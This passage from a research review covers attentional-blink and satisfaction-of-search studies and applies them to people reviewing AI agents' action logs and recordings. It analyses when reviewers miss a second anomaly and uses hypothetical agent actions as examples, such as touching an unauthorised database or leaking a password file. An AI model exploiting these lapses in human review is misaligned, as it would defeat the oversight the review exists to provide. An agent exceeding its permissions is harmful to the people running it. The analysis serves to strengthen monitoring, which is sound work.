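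If Drew and colleagues are right, a hard decision enlarges the blink only when people have to make it at once. Reviewers must answer an approval prompt before the agent continues, but someone reading a finished log can make a note and come back.

Visser's results seem to conflict with this. When Visser made the size of the first target harder to judge, the blink grew only if that target was unmasked. Drew and colleagues found that difficulty had an effect with a strong mask but not with a weak one. They suggest that the mask affects different steps in the two tasks. If people are still working out what the target looks like, the mask cuts that work short, whether it is hard or easy. If they have already identified the target and must search their memory, the mask can't end the search, but it does prevent them from postponing work on the target. Nobody has tested this explanation directly,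 but it fits both groups' results.

### Two targets that need the same kind of processing

How much the first target interferes also depends on what the second requires. Makarov and Gorbunova describe experiments in which telling digits apart made people worse at telling letters apart for some time afterwards, but not faces. The researchers who ran the experiments proposed that people recognise digits and letters by their individual features, and faces by their overall arrangement. On this view, the blink gets worse the more the two targets compete for the same processing.

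In another experiment, people had to report whether each of two faces was male or female, and could ignore the faces' expressions. The blink depended on whether the faces were the same gender, but not on whether their expressions were similar.

Makarov and Gorbunova tested the effect of similarity in appearance. Twenty-five students looked for a yellow shape and then a blue one in a stream of green shapes. They identified the second shape better when it had the same form or size as the first. This improvement did not vary reliably with lag, so it was an overall gain in accuracy. The result suggests that a second target can be easier to identify when it looks like the first, even though two targets interfere with each other when they require the same kind of processing.

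Log entries differ in appearance and in the judgement they require. Two database commands may look alike, and both may require the reviewer to work out which database the agent was allowed to change. A leaked password file requires a different judgement. These experiments give some reason to expect more interference between the two commands than between a command and the file. However, the experiments used letters, faces and shapes, and the commands' similar appearance might partly offset the effect.

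### The ceiling argument

In the experiments that had found larger blinks after harder targets, Spalek and colleagues noticed that the accuracy curves for easy and hard first targets converged near 100% at long lags. In the experiments that found no such effect, the curves stayed roughly parallel and below that level.

An example shows how the limit could create a false result. Suppose that after a hard first target, accuracy on the second rises from 50% at a short lag to 80% at a long one, a blink of 30 points. After an easy first target, people do 25 points better at every lag. Accuracy should then rise from 75% to 105%, but nobody can score more than 100%. The measured blink is therefore 25 points:

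| | Short lag | Long lag | Blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard first target | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Easy first target, without a limit | 75 | 105 | 30 |
| Easy first target, as measured | 75 | 100 | 25 |

The easy target seems to make the blink five points smaller, though difficulty has no effect on the blink's size in this example. If people also press the wrong key on one trial in twenty, they can't score more than 95%, and the false difference grows to ten points.

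The ceiling problem is real and makes many of the older results hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. If the delay account is right, the curves for hard and easy first targets should meet at long lags, because by then people have finished processing either kind. If the second target is easy to see, the curves will meet near 100%, and a ceiling effect would produce the same graph.

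In Visser's data, for example, the blink was 9 percentage points after a lone letter and 53 after a letter shown with four others. People who reported the lone letter had little trouble with the second target at any lag, while those who had to pick the letter out from four others often missed the second target at short lags. One can describe the lone-letter result as a large blink hidden by the ceiling, but for the true curves to be parallel, accuracy after the lone letter would have had to rise another 44 points, to far above 100%.

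Whether two curves are parallel also depends on the scale. In the example, the odds of a correct answer after a hard first target quadruple from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the odds after an easy first target also quadruple, from 3:1 to 12:1, accuracy rises from 75% to about 92%. The two blinks are then equal in odds, but in percentage points the blink is 30 after the hard target and about 17 after the easy one, and no score has to exceed 100%.

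Wierda and colleagues analysed their word experiment with a statistical model based on odds. In that model, making the first word about 2.7 times as common raised the odds of identifying the second by roughly 8% at lag 7 and 24% at lag 2. Odds have no upper limit, so the 100% ceiling is a less likely explanation for this difference, although using odds wouldn't remove the effect of occasional slips. Spalek and colleagues describe their survey as selective. It omits the experiments by Wierda and colleagues and by Burt and colleagues, as well as the contrast experiments by Christmann and Leuthold, Chua, and Nielsen and Andersen.

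Nielsen and Andersen's result at 200 milliseconds is also hard to attribute to a ceiling, because they set the second letter's contrast so that people would name it about half the time. The blink was larger after the easier first letter, so their result doesn't support the usual prediction either.

The ceiling argument also applies to earlier evidence for the delay account. Giesbrecht and Di Lollo had found almost no blink when nothing followed the second target. In *The attentional blink is not affected by backward masking of T2*, Jannati, Spalek and colleagues (2012), including Di Lollo, retested this by tracking the threshold for identifying the second target, a measure that isn't capped at 100%. They found that masking the second target made no difference to the blink. This weakens the claim that people miss the second target mainly because the next item overwrites it.

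### What response times show

Response time has no upper limit, so measuring it avoids the ceiling on accuracy. Spalek and colleagues rely on two experiments that Lagroix, Di Lollo and Spalek presented at a conference in 2015. The first target involved numbers whose printed size either matched their value or conflicted with it, as when a small number appears in large type. Conflict makes the judgement harder. The experiments were identical except that one measured accuracy on the second target and the other measured how quickly people responded to it.

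In the accuracy experiment, accuracy after the easy and hard targets converged at long lags, and the blink seemed larger after the hard target (p = 0.012). In the response-time experiment, people were slower after the hard target by about the same amount at each lag (p = 0.69 for the interaction with lag). Spalek and colleagues conclude that difficulty did not affect the size of the blink, and that the ceiling on accuracy made it seem to.

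The comparison supports their argument, but it is limited evidence for a general rule. Judging by the published statistics, the response-time experiment had 26 participants, and failing to find a difference in a group that size doesn't show that there is none.

A queue can also produce parallel response-time curves. Suppose an easy first target takes 400 milliseconds to process and a hard one takes 500. A second target that arrives after 100 milliseconds waits 300 in the easy case and 400 in the hard one. If it arrives after 300 milliseconds, it waits 100 or 200. The hard target adds 100 milliseconds both times. The curves meet only when the lag reaches 500 milliseconds, which is long enough to process either first target. Parallel curves are therefore evidence against a queue only if the experiment includes lags at which the second target no longer has to wait.

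Other response times conflict with Spalek and colleagues' conclusion. In Jolicœur and Dell'Acqua's experiment with letters and tones, having more letters to remember slowed the response to the tone mainly at short lags. Spalek and colleagues cite two other experiments from the same paper as showing parallel curves. They suggest that in the remaining experiments, the curves may have converged at long lags because people could not respond any faster. That is possible, but a queue also predicts this convergence, because at long lags the second target no longer has to wait for the first to be processed.

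### Lower accuracy at every lag

Spalek and colleagues write that the difficulty of the first target has "a marked effect on the overall level" of performance on the second. The areas calculated for Chun and Potter's experiment imply that people identified the second letter roughly ten percentage points less often after the hard first letter, averaged over lags from 200 to 600 milliseconds. The second letter was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the first.

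Most of the studies in their survey show a similar drop, but some experiments outside it do not. In Drew and colleagues' first experiment, people did no worse overall when they had to check sixteen objects instead of one. In Nielsen and Andersen's first experiment, making the first letter fainter did not lower accuracy on the second.

Nobody has explained the drop. Spalek and colleagues speculate that a hard first target acts like a list that a person has to remember throughout the trial, since longer lists also lower accuracy about equally at every lag. They think the level and the magnitude of the blink probably depend on separate mechanisms.

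If a hard anomaly only prolongs the blink, the added risk of missing a second one should pass within a second or so after the reviewer has dealt with the first. But if the hard anomaly lowers accuracy at every lag, a short pause might not help. These experiments can't show how long the lower accuracy would last, because their longest lags were mostly under a second.

The dispute is not settled. There appears to be no published reply to Spalek and colleagues, and no experiment since 2021 designed to test their argument. Researchers still use the bottleneck model, which implies the older prediction. Guida, Kim and colleagues (2024), for example, relied on it in *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*. The evidence doesn't justify Spalek and colleagues' flat statement that difficulty has no effect on magnitude. The word experiments and Drew and colleagues'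 third experiment give some reason to think that a hard-to-judge first target enlarges the blink, at least when people can't postpone the judgement. But the effects are modest, and they don't appear with every kind of difficulty.

A better test would make the second target hard enough that people miss it fairly often even when they ignore the first. In the Padua replication, people who looked only for the X found it about 75% of the time. If accuracy recovered to that level after both easy and hard first targets, but took longer after hard ones, the 100% limit could not explain the difference. Spalek and colleagues could still object that a brief, faint target sets its own limit on accuracy. Tracking the threshold for the second target, as Jannati and colleagues did, would also answer that objection, provided the lags ran well past one second.

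## Can the blink occur while someone reads an action log?

A blink is plausible when a reviewer watches a screen recording at high speed, but unlikely when they read entries at their own pace. Whether a hard first anomaly prolongs the blink matters only if a blink can happen during review at all. Carrying the laboratory result over to an action log takes four premises:

1. The second anomaly reaches the reviewer within about half a second of the first.
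2. Something else replaces it before the reviewer has taken it in.
3. The reviewer can't go back to it.
4. The first anomaly still occupies the reviewer when the second arrives.

The half second in the first premise is the upper end of the usual blink window. The kind of material seems to matter much less than the timing. Makarov and Gorbunova list experiments in which a blink occurred with words, faces, colours, scenes, sounds and touch.

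Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1995), in *Similarity Determines the Attentional Blink*, report that the blink does not occur when the stream pauses briefly just after the first target. The evidence is mixed on whether the second target must also be replaced quickly for the blink to occur, but in blink experiments that target disappears within a fraction of a second whether or not anything follows it. A log entry often stays on the screen for seconds or minutes, so a reviewer who is slow to get to it can still read it.

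The last premise is that the reviewer noticed the first anomaly. Ophir, Sherman and Lamy (2018), in *An attentional blink in the absence of spatial attention*, found that a blink can occur even when people aren't attending to the place where the first event appears, but only if they consciously detect that event. People detect a white letter almost immediately, but a reviewer may realise that a database command is dangerous only after comparing it with earlier entries, so it isn't obvious when the half second should start.

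### A blink without a stream

*Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, 2013) provides the best evidence that a blink can occur without a forced stream. Its 28 participants searched still displays of 25 items for T shapes among L shapes. Each display stayed up until the participant pressed the space bar or 15 seconds had passed. On 80% of trials there were two Ts, a dark one that was easy to spot and a faint one, and on the rest there was only one. Participants clicked on each T they found while a camera tracked their eyes.

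Participants found the faint T 85.1% of the time when it was alone, but only 69.5% when they had already found the dark one. That gap could have several causes, so the researchers looked at its timing. They measured how long after leaving the dark T a participant's eyes landed on the faint one, and grouped these looks into intervals by that delay. The first interval lasted 135 milliseconds. The rest lasted 270 each, the average time a participant took to look at a harmless item (210 milliseconds) and move to the next (60).

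Participants detected the faint T less often when they looked at it 135 to 405 milliseconds after the dark one than 945 to 1,215 milliseconds after (p = 0.003). The difference was about one standard deviation (d = 0.96). They also detected it more often in the first 135 milliseconds than in the interval that followed, which resembles lag-1 sparing, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.040).

These figures count only cases where the participant's eyes landed on the faint T, so the dip can't be due to people giving up the search early. Participants also looked at the targets they missed for about as long soon after the dark T as they did later. Distance doesn't explain the dip either, because accuracy was highest close to the dark T and fell steadily further away.

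So something like a blink can occur even when the experimenter doesn't replace the items. The participants in effect made their own stream by looking away from each item after about a fifth of a second. This is fairly similar to skimming a page of log entries, but much less like reading them.

It is less clear how much of the gap between 85.1% and 69.5% comes from the dip. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff attribute the misses to the blink-like effect in their abstract, but in their discussion they claim only that it is at least part of the cause. The experiment also lacked the usual control condition, in which participants ignore the first target. In their earlier report of the experiment, *Self-Induced attentional blink* (2012), they said it remained to be seen whether the dip and the standard blink share a mechanism.

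Participants who missed a target on one look did not always miss it for the whole trial. On the graph in the 2012 report, detection stays between 25% and 60% in every interval, yet participants found the faint T on 69.5% of these trials. They evidently found many of the faint Ts at other moments in the search, some probably on a second look. They had good reason to look again, because they knew a display might hold two targets, and most did. A log reviewer who has found one anomaly has much less reason to expect another.

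In *Grabbing Your Attention*, a dissertation that reprints the study, Adamo (2016) also tested the link by giving the same people a standard blink task and a search for several targets. If the blink causes misses in search, people with a larger blink should miss more second targets. The size of a person's blink did not reliably predict their misses, but how well they recovered from it did, so the results partially support the link at best.

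A thesis from Macquarie University, *The influence of attentional capacity limits on multiple target visual search*, found the dip again in two experiments, and about an hour of training reduced it. The dip was larger when the first target was conspicuous than when it was faint. According to the thesis, this suggests that limited attention contributes to the misses. But a faint target is harder to identify, so if difficulty increased the dip, the faint target should have caused the larger one. The result fits better with Chua's proposal that a conspicuous target captures attention. It doesn't support the idea that a hard first anomaly causes more misses in self-paced search, although difficulty here meant that a target was hard to see, not hard to judge.

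### Sentences, tones and traffic

People read text, including log entries, differently from a string of unrelated letters. Potter, Wyble and Olejarczyk (2011), in *Attention Blinks for Selection, Not Perception or Memory*, showed people sentences one word at a time at about ten words a second. People could repeat a whole sentence accurately, but when they had to pick out two target words instead, such as two red ones, they often missed the second if it came soon after the first.

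Potter and colleagues then asked people to do both tasks at once. People could still repeat the sentence fairly accurately and still had trouble picking out the second target word. They seem to have read the word and been able to remember it, but not registered it as a target. Something similar would explain how a reviewer could read an entry about a leaked password file, and perhaps even describe it afterwards, without flagging it.

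When the targets were digits inserted into the sentence, the blink disappeared if people also had to report the sentence. In *Temporal Limits of Selection and Memory Encoding*, Nieuwenstein and Potter (2006) had compared the same two tasks using six letters shown one after another. People asked to report only some of the letters showed a blink. According to *Whole report versus partial report in RSVP sentences*, those asked to report all of them did not, and their accuracy fell more gradually from the first letter to the last. Nieuwenstein and Potter concluded that the blink comes from selecting targets rather than from storing the first one, which counts against the two-stage model.

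Looking for anomalies is a selection task, which is the kind more prone to a blink in this comparison. Someone who reads a log to summarise it might therefore be less prone to a blink than someone who looks only for dangerous actions. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it may not hold for logs, because whole sentences may be so easy to report due to the connections between their words, and log entries aren't connected in the same way.

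Batterink and Neville (2013), in *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness*, showed people sentences one word at a time at a more ordinary reading speed of 300 milliseconds a word, or 200 words a minute. Participants then judged whether each sentence was grammatical. In the ungrammatical ones, a preposition came too early, as in "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire". During each sentence, participants also heard a tone and had to press a key as fast as possible to show whether it was low, medium or high.

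People caught 89% of the errors when the tone came well after the misplaced word, and 51% when it came 200 milliseconds before the word. They wrongly rejected 6% of correct sentences in both cases, so they had not simply become more reluctant to report errors. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.0 to 1.6.

The response times fit the delay account. When people missed an error, they typically took 712 milliseconds to respond to the tone, so they were still dealing with the tone about half a second after the misplaced word appeared. By then, the next word had replaced the misplaced one. They responded about 34 milliseconds more slowly than when the sentence was correct, and their brain activity showed an early reaction to the error, so they had processed the misplaced word to some extent without becoming aware of it.

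The drop is probably exaggerated. Forty-three people completed the experiment, but Batterink and Neville analysed only the 24 who had enough trials of every kind, including missed errors. This excluded anyone who rarely missed an error after the tone. The experiment also compared only tones just before the error with tones well after it, so it can't show how quickly people recover.

In a driving simulator, people have more time to respond to the second event. Huizeling, Wang and colleagues tested 118 drivers aged 18 to 91 in *Age-Related Changes in Attentional Refocusing during Simulated Driving* (2020). A car pulled in front of them and braked, and after another 3 or 30 metres a road sign with twelve city names appeared. Drivers had to find "Birmingham" on it and indicate left or right. Every age group got more than 95% of the signs right. Drivers responded more slowly when they had just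 braked, but they were not noticeably less accurate.

They were also slower when the sign came after 30 metres than after 3, the opposite of what a fading blink would produce. Huizeling and colleagues suggest this was because the sign was less predictable after the longer gap. They give the two delays as roughly 0.14 and 1.42 seconds at the 70 mph speed limit, although at that speed the distances take about 0.10 and 0.97 seconds. With either set of figures, neither delay falls in the part of the window where a blink is usually strongest. The experiment is still a useful example of a second event that people can look at for long enough to respond correctly, if late.

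Other studies of realistic scenes provide less evidence about the blink. Neuroscience News' *When you spot 1 driving hazard, you may be missing another* covers experiments in which finding one hazard made drivers more likely to miss another in the same scene, but these did not establish a half-second time course. *Eye Movements during Dynamic Scene Viewing are Affected by Visual Attention Skills* relates people's susceptibility to the blink to their eye movements while watching video-game footage, not to which events they miss. No published study appears to have tested the blink with scrolling text or an agent's log.

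### Timing in the four forms of review

The premises hold to very different degrees in the four forms of review:

| | Second item within half a second | Replaced before the reviewer takes it in | Going back | First item still occupies the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Rarely | No | Can reread before answering | Possibly |
| Finished log | Only the start of the next entry | Only if the reviewer looks away | Can reread at any time | Possibly |
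| Live console | At two or more lines a second | In a burst | Can usually scroll back | Yes |
| Sped-up recording | Often | Often | Can rewind, but has to notice something first | Yes, unless paused |

A blink is least likely at an approval prompt, because the prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. If several prompts are waiting, the next may appear as soon as the user answers one. A user who is still thinking about the previous action will take the new one in more slowly, much as people in the experiments were slower to respond to a tone. They could miss it by pressing "accept" within half a second, but that is only enough time to read two words at 240 words a minute, so someone who approves actions that fast isn't reading them, whatever came before.

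In a finished log, two anomalies are usually too far apart for the blink to affect the second. A 30-word entry takes 7.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In the opening example, three entries separate the database command from the leaked file, so the reviewer reaches the file 22.5 seconds after leaving the command. The blink's limit is half a second, so it would not be the reason if the reviewer missed the file.

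A blink is more plausible when the two anomalies are in adjacent entries. Half a second after leaving the first entry, the reviewer has read two words of the second. A blink might hide a short command at the start of that entry, but the reviewer still has seven seconds to notice what the rest of the entry does.

If a reviewer instead skims, glancing at each entry for as long as Adamo and colleagues' participants looked at each harmless item, their eyes reach the next entry about 60 milliseconds after leaving the first anomaly and the entry after that at about 330 milliseconds. That later entry falls within the dip, so a plain anomaly there would be easier to miss. In the experiment, the interval also restarted whenever a participant looked back at the first target, so a reviewer who keeps glancing back at a suspicious command while scanning the page could go through the dip several times.

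This applies only to anomalies that a person can recognise at a glance, such as a familiar dangerous command. No one can tell in a fifth of a second whether a database address belongs to the live system. A reviewer who skims past that kind of anomaly would probably miss it even without a blink.

A live console can print ten lines a second. A reviewer who tries to read every line then has 100 milliseconds for each, the same as for each letter in a standard blink experiment. According to the review *Visual attention*, people can pick out a single letter almost perfectly at that rate. But someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through less than half a word of each log line. A ten-word line takes them 2.5 seconds, during which 25 more arrive, so most of the anomalies they miss at this speed will be in lines they never read.

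A blink could still affect what a reviewer catches at a glance, such as two red error labels that appear 300 milliseconds apart. But each line stays in a 40-line window for four seconds, so the reviewer has time to look again. Batterink and Neville's tone interfered because the misplaced word was gone before people had finished responding. If a reviewer takes 0.7 seconds to answer an alert, they still have more than three seconds to read a line that appeared with it. In a burst of several hundred lines a second, the lines disappear too quickly to read, with or without a blink.

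A sped-up recording comes closest to meeting all four premises. Two events that happened four seconds apart are half a second apart at eight times speed. The faster the playback, the longer the stretch of the agent's work that falls within the usual blink window:

| Playback speed | Gap between events that becomes 200 to 500 milliseconds |
|---|---|
| 2× | 0.4 to 1 second |
| 4× | 0.8 to 2 seconds |
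| 8× | 1.6 to 4 seconds |
| 20× | 4 to 10 seconds |

If an agent acts every two seconds, its consecutive actions are one second apart in a recording played at double speed, which is outside the window. At four times speed they are at its outer edge, and at eight times speed well inside it. Unlike a log line, an action in a recording may also be recognisable from a single frame, for example when a file-sharing page opens with a password file selected.

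The risk also depends on how long each action stays visible on the screen. A command typed into a terminal may remain there for many more actions, so the reviewer has more than one chance to see it. A dialog box that the agent opens, confirms and closes within two seconds is visible for at most a quarter of a second at eight times speed. Reviewers are most likely to miss such brief events during a blink.

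A hard first anomaly adds a separate problem if the reviewer lets the recording run, rather than pausing it, while they think. If they spend a minute puzzling over the database command while the recording plays at eight times speed, they give only part of their attention to the next eight minutes of the agent's work. Blink experiments can't be used to estimate how much they would miss, because people in those experiments identify the first target in well under a second.

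## Missing a second anomaly after finding the first

The attentional blink is unlikely to make someone miss an entry when they read a finished log at their own pace, but a slower effect could. In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that once they had found one abnormality in an X-ray, they were more likely to miss another in the same image, even though they could have kept looking. They called this satisfaction of search. Psychologists have since found the same tendency in students searching for letters on a screen. They use the term "subsequent search miss" for a target that someone misses because they already found another in the same display.

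Subsequent search misses, like the blink, depend on the person having noticed the first target, but they occur in displays that stay visible for many seconds, so the person can look at any part again. The self-induced blink that Adamo, Cain and Mitroff reported may cause some of these misses, but it can't explain why someone who searches for another ten seconds still doesn't find the second target.

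Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, attribute up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology to this effect. These errors are a closer parallel to ordinary log review than the attentional blink, because an X-ray, like a finished log, stays available for as long as the reviewer needs it.

### Faces in a forest

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a task that resembles reading X-rays but needs no medical training. People searched photographs of dense forest and jungle for semi-transparent faces. Some faces stood out from the background and others were hard to tell apart from it.

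The researchers made three versions of each of 36 scenes: one with an obvious face, one with a faint face, and one with both. The faint face was identical and in the same place whether or not the scene also had an obvious one. Each participant saw only one version of each scene. Another 24 scenes contained one obvious face or none.

Participants clicked on each face they found, rated how sure they were that it was there, and judged whether it was happy or angry. They then went on searching until they chose to end the trial. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes. Eighteen radiologists at a congress in Vienna did a version half as long. These are the percentages of faces that each group found:

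| | 60 lay participants | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face alone | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| Faint face beside an obvious one | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Obvious face alone | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| Obvious face beside a faint one | 95.0 | 94.4 |

Both groups found the faint face less often when the scene also had an obvious one. The result for the lay participants is solid (p < 0.001). The drop among the radiologists is larger but less certain. Each radiologist saw only six scenes of each kind, and the percentages work out to 74 of 108 faint faces found when they were alone and 54 of 108 when they were beside an obvious one. The published p-value of 0.005 appears to come from a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test gives about 0.01. Hollingworth and colleagues estimated that they needed 40 participants, and they treat the radiologists' results as a supplement. The experiment suggests that the radiologists'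 experience didn't protect them in an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show that radiologists are more prone to the effect than other people.

As with the blink, a lower hit rate could mean people had become more reluctant to report anything. The lay participants clicked on a place without a face in 4.6% of the scenes with one face and 3.2% of those with two. The difference is small, and shorter searches should also produce fewer wrong clicks. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, early radiology studies with X-ray film mostly found fewer hits and no change in false alarms, while later studies with computed images tended to find fewer of both. Some of the misses in the later studies may therefore come from reluctance to report a second abnormality.

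### Why the effect is easily overstated

Because the effect concerns what happens after someone finds a target, psychologists have usually measured it using only the two-target trials on which a person found the obvious target first. They compare how often people then find the faint target with how often they find it when it is alone. Selecting trials this way makes the effect look larger than it is.

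People tend to start with whichever target is easier for them to find on that trial. When researchers discard the trials on which people found the faint target first, they discard many on which it happened to be easy to find. The trials that contain only the faint target still include such easy cases. The faint target will therefore seem harder to find after an obvious one, even if finding the obvious one had no effect.

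Matched images, such as the three versions of each forest scene, keep the backgrounds and targets the same in both conditions. In 2019, Adamo and other researchers tried to remove the selection bias in the same way, by comparing each target that people found second, or missed, with the same target alone in an otherwise identical display.

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, argue that this removes little of the bias, because difficulty also depends on things like brief lapses of attention. They checked this with the 2019 data. People found the faint target first in about 28% of the two-target displays. If the layout had made the faint target easier to find, people should also have found it faster than the obvious target when each appeared alone in the same layout. That was true of only 12% of all displays, not far above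 the roughly 8% expected by chance.

But some targets are consistently hard to find. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, showed 22 people each display twice. When a display held one high-contrast and one low-contrast T, people missed a T both times in 17.8% of displays, compared with 4.8% when both Ts had high contrast. They missed the same T twice much more often than expected by chance. A reviewer who misses a second anomaly might have missed it even if it had been the only one.

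Becker and colleagues solve this by calculating how often people would find the second target if the first had no effect on them, with the selection bias included. The test target is the target of interest, and the added target is the other one. P(A) is the probability of finding the test target, and s is the share of trials in which people found the test target second, out of all trials in which they found both.

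Consider only the trials on which a person finds the added target. If that has no effect on the rest of the search, the person finds the test target second on a proportion P(A) × s of these trials and misses it on 1 − P(A). The usual measure discards the remaining trials, on which the test target came first. The expected result is therefore:

P(A) × s ÷ (P(A) × s + 1 − P(A))

Suppose, for example, that someone searches 100 displays with two targets each:

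| Outcome | Displays |
|---|---|
| Found both, test target second | 35 |
| Found both, test target first | 5 |
| Found only the added target | 50 |
| Found only the test target | 10 |

In 85 displays, the person found the added target first, or found nothing else, and they went on to find the test target in 35 of these, or 41%. They found it in 50 of the 100 displays overall, so P(A) is 0.5, and s is 35 ÷ 40, or 0.875. The expected result is 0.4375 ÷ 0.9375, or 47%. Finding the added target therefore seems to have lowered the detection rate for the test target by about five percentage points. Comparing 41% directly with 50% would have suggested a drop of nine points.

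This example takes P(A) from the two-target displays, following the formula as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues present it. Becker and colleagues take it from displays where the test target is alone, and the choice can change the conclusion. If the person in the example finds the test target 60% of the time when it is alone, the expected result rises to 57% and the shortfall to about 16 points. The added target may already have lowered the hit rate in two-target displays, so a P(A) from those displays can hide the effect.

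In the forest experiment, whether finding one face appears to make people miss the other depends on which scenes are used to estimate P(A). After finding the obvious face first, the lay participants found the faint one 46.2% of the time. If P(A) comes from the scenes where the faint face was alone, the expected figure is 55.4%, and the difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.003). If it comes from the scenes with two faces, a rough calculation from the group averages gives an expected figure of about 45%, and the effect would seem not to exist. People nearly always found the obvious face, so the two-face scenes alone contain almost no evidence of how well they find the faint one without it.

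With Becker and colleagues' version, the lay participants' detection rate was about 9 percentage points lower than expected, compared with 12 if one ignores the bias. The radiologists' rate was about 19 points lower (47.4% observed, 66.3% expected).

Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students had searched for Ts and Os. The usual measure showed a significant effect in both experiments, but the corrected measure showed no significant effect in either. In the 2019 data, the correction roughly halved the effect size, though the effect remained significant. Many older papers don't report enough detail to apply the correction, so it isn't clear how many of their effects are real.

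A simpler check is to count every detection of the test target, whether it was found first or second, and compare displays with and without the added target. The table of forest results uses this method. It avoids the selection bias but can understate the effect, because it includes trials on which the test target was found first.

All of these measures also depend on how well people find a target when it is the only one. *Great expectations* describes an experiment in which two groups found both targets about equally often, on 56% and 53% of trials. The measured effect still differed significantly between the groups, because it compares how well people find the second target with how well they find a single target. A study of log review would therefore need to show some reviewers the second anomaly without the first, in an otherwise identical log.

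### Stopping early

The oldest explanation for subsequent search misses is that people stop searching too soon. A radiologist deciding whether an image is normal has an answer after finding one abnormality. Similarly, a log reviewer deciding whether to pass or fail a whole run can fail it after finding one dangerous database command.

For a long time, the evidence seemed to contradict this explanation. Berbaum and colleagues found in 1991 that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. People who search for letters rarely stop immediately after finding the first target. In a 1995 study, radiologists did spend less time on images with several abnormalities, but they had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the result is hard to interpret.

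Hollingworth and colleagues point out that total viewing time includes the time a person spends examining and reporting the first target, which can conceal a shorter search for the second. They cite a later study by Berbaum and colleagues of chest CT scans, which consist of images of successive slices of the body. When an artificial nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others. The total time did not change significantly.

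In the forest experiment, lay participants who missed a faint face searched for an average of 16.5 seconds before giving up when it was the only face, and 12.8 seconds when they had already found an obvious one. These figures exclude the time they spent reporting faces. Radiologists searched for 31.9 seconds when the faint face was alone and 21.2 seconds when they had found the obvious one. The 21.2 seconds includes the time spent reporting the obvious face, which the researchers couldn't subtract because of a programming error, so the real difference is probably larger.

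Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long each lay participant kept searching after finding an obvious face in a scene with no other face. Participants' averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the obvious face reduced their detection of faint ones by less (r = −0.32). The researchers could not run the same analysis for the radiologists because of the missing response times.

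The second correlation is more direct evidence for the explanation, because patient searchers should find more faint faces whether or not there is an obvious one. It is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people. The study didn't assign search times, so the correlation can't show how many misses an extra ten seconds would prevent. But an earlier study of letter search found a similar relationship, even after controlling for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task. Together with the shorter search times, this makes early stopping a likely cause of at least some of the misses.

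Stopping early was also fairly sensible in this experiment, because there was less likely to be another face to find after an obvious one. Only 12 of the 36 scenes with an obvious face (a third) had a second face, while 12 of the 24 scenes without an obvious face (half) had a faint one. Participants didn't know these proportions, but they may have picked up on them. In related work by Stothart and Brockmole, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

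In an agent's log, by contrast, one anomaly could make another more likely, because an agent that has misunderstood its permissions once may act on the same misunderstanding again. A reviewer who relaxed after finding the first would be doing so just when a second anomaly was more likely. However, a log has a last entry, so a reviewer can tell whether they have read to the end, while someone searching a forest scene can't be sure they have looked everywhere.

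Early stopping doesn't explain the miss in the opening example, because the reviewer did read the entry. Eye-tracking studies suggest that people often miss things they have looked at. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In searches for letters, though, people had looked at only about half of the second targets they missed.

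### Looking for more of the same

A second explanation, which radiologists call a perceptual set, is that finding one target makes people look for others like it. A radiologist who finds a broken rib may start looking for more fractures and overlook a lung nodule.

The best evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a mobile app in which players search simulated baggage for a wide range of prohibited items. Biggs (2017) reports in *Getting satisfied with “satisfaction of search”* that players missed fewer second items when the two items had the same colour or belonged together, as guns and bullets do. They missed the fewest when the two items were identical, but even then finding the first made them miss some second items.

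Experience may weaken the effect. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, novices missed more second lesions when these differed from the first, while experienced searchers found similar and dissimilar lesions equally often. Both groups took longer to find dissimilar lesions, so a reviewer who stops early might miss a dissimilar anomaly that they could have found with more time.

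People may also miss an unusual second target simply because it is unusual. In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022) had participants search pictures of everyday objects for common and rare kinds of target. Participants found the common kinds faster and more accurately, whichever kind they found first, and showed no sign of subsequent search misses. If reviewers often miss leaked passwords after finding a database error, it would be worth checking whether they also miss them when there is no earlier anomaly.

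Some of the blink experiments suggest that a dangerous database command would interfere more with noticing a second such command than with noticing a leaked password file. The search experiments suggest the opposite, and they are a better guide to reviewing a finished log because their items stay visible, as log entries do. But the similar targets in those experiments were alike in appearance or category, and nobody has tested similarity between an agent's actions.

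### Attention and memory

The third explanation, resource depletion, is closest to the attentional-capacity account of the blink. A person who has found one target may keep its appearance and location in mind, which leaves less attention and working memory (the small store for information in use) for the rest of the search.

Several findings fit this idea. Distracting items close to a target made it harder to find when people had already found another target, but not when it was the only one. Movement in the display also increased subsequent search misses. People missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they had found it, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of it.

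Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, tested the role of memory more directly. In three experiments, people had to remember colours or shapes while they searched. This extra load had no effect on how well they found the second target, though it should have increased subsequent search misses if those came from a shortage of working memory. Searching for two targets did make people worse at the memory task when both tasks used the same visual feature.

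This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. But a found target could still take up memory, because participants may have kept up their searching by putting less effort into the memory task. Remembering a few colours is also much less demanding than working out what an agent had permission to do.

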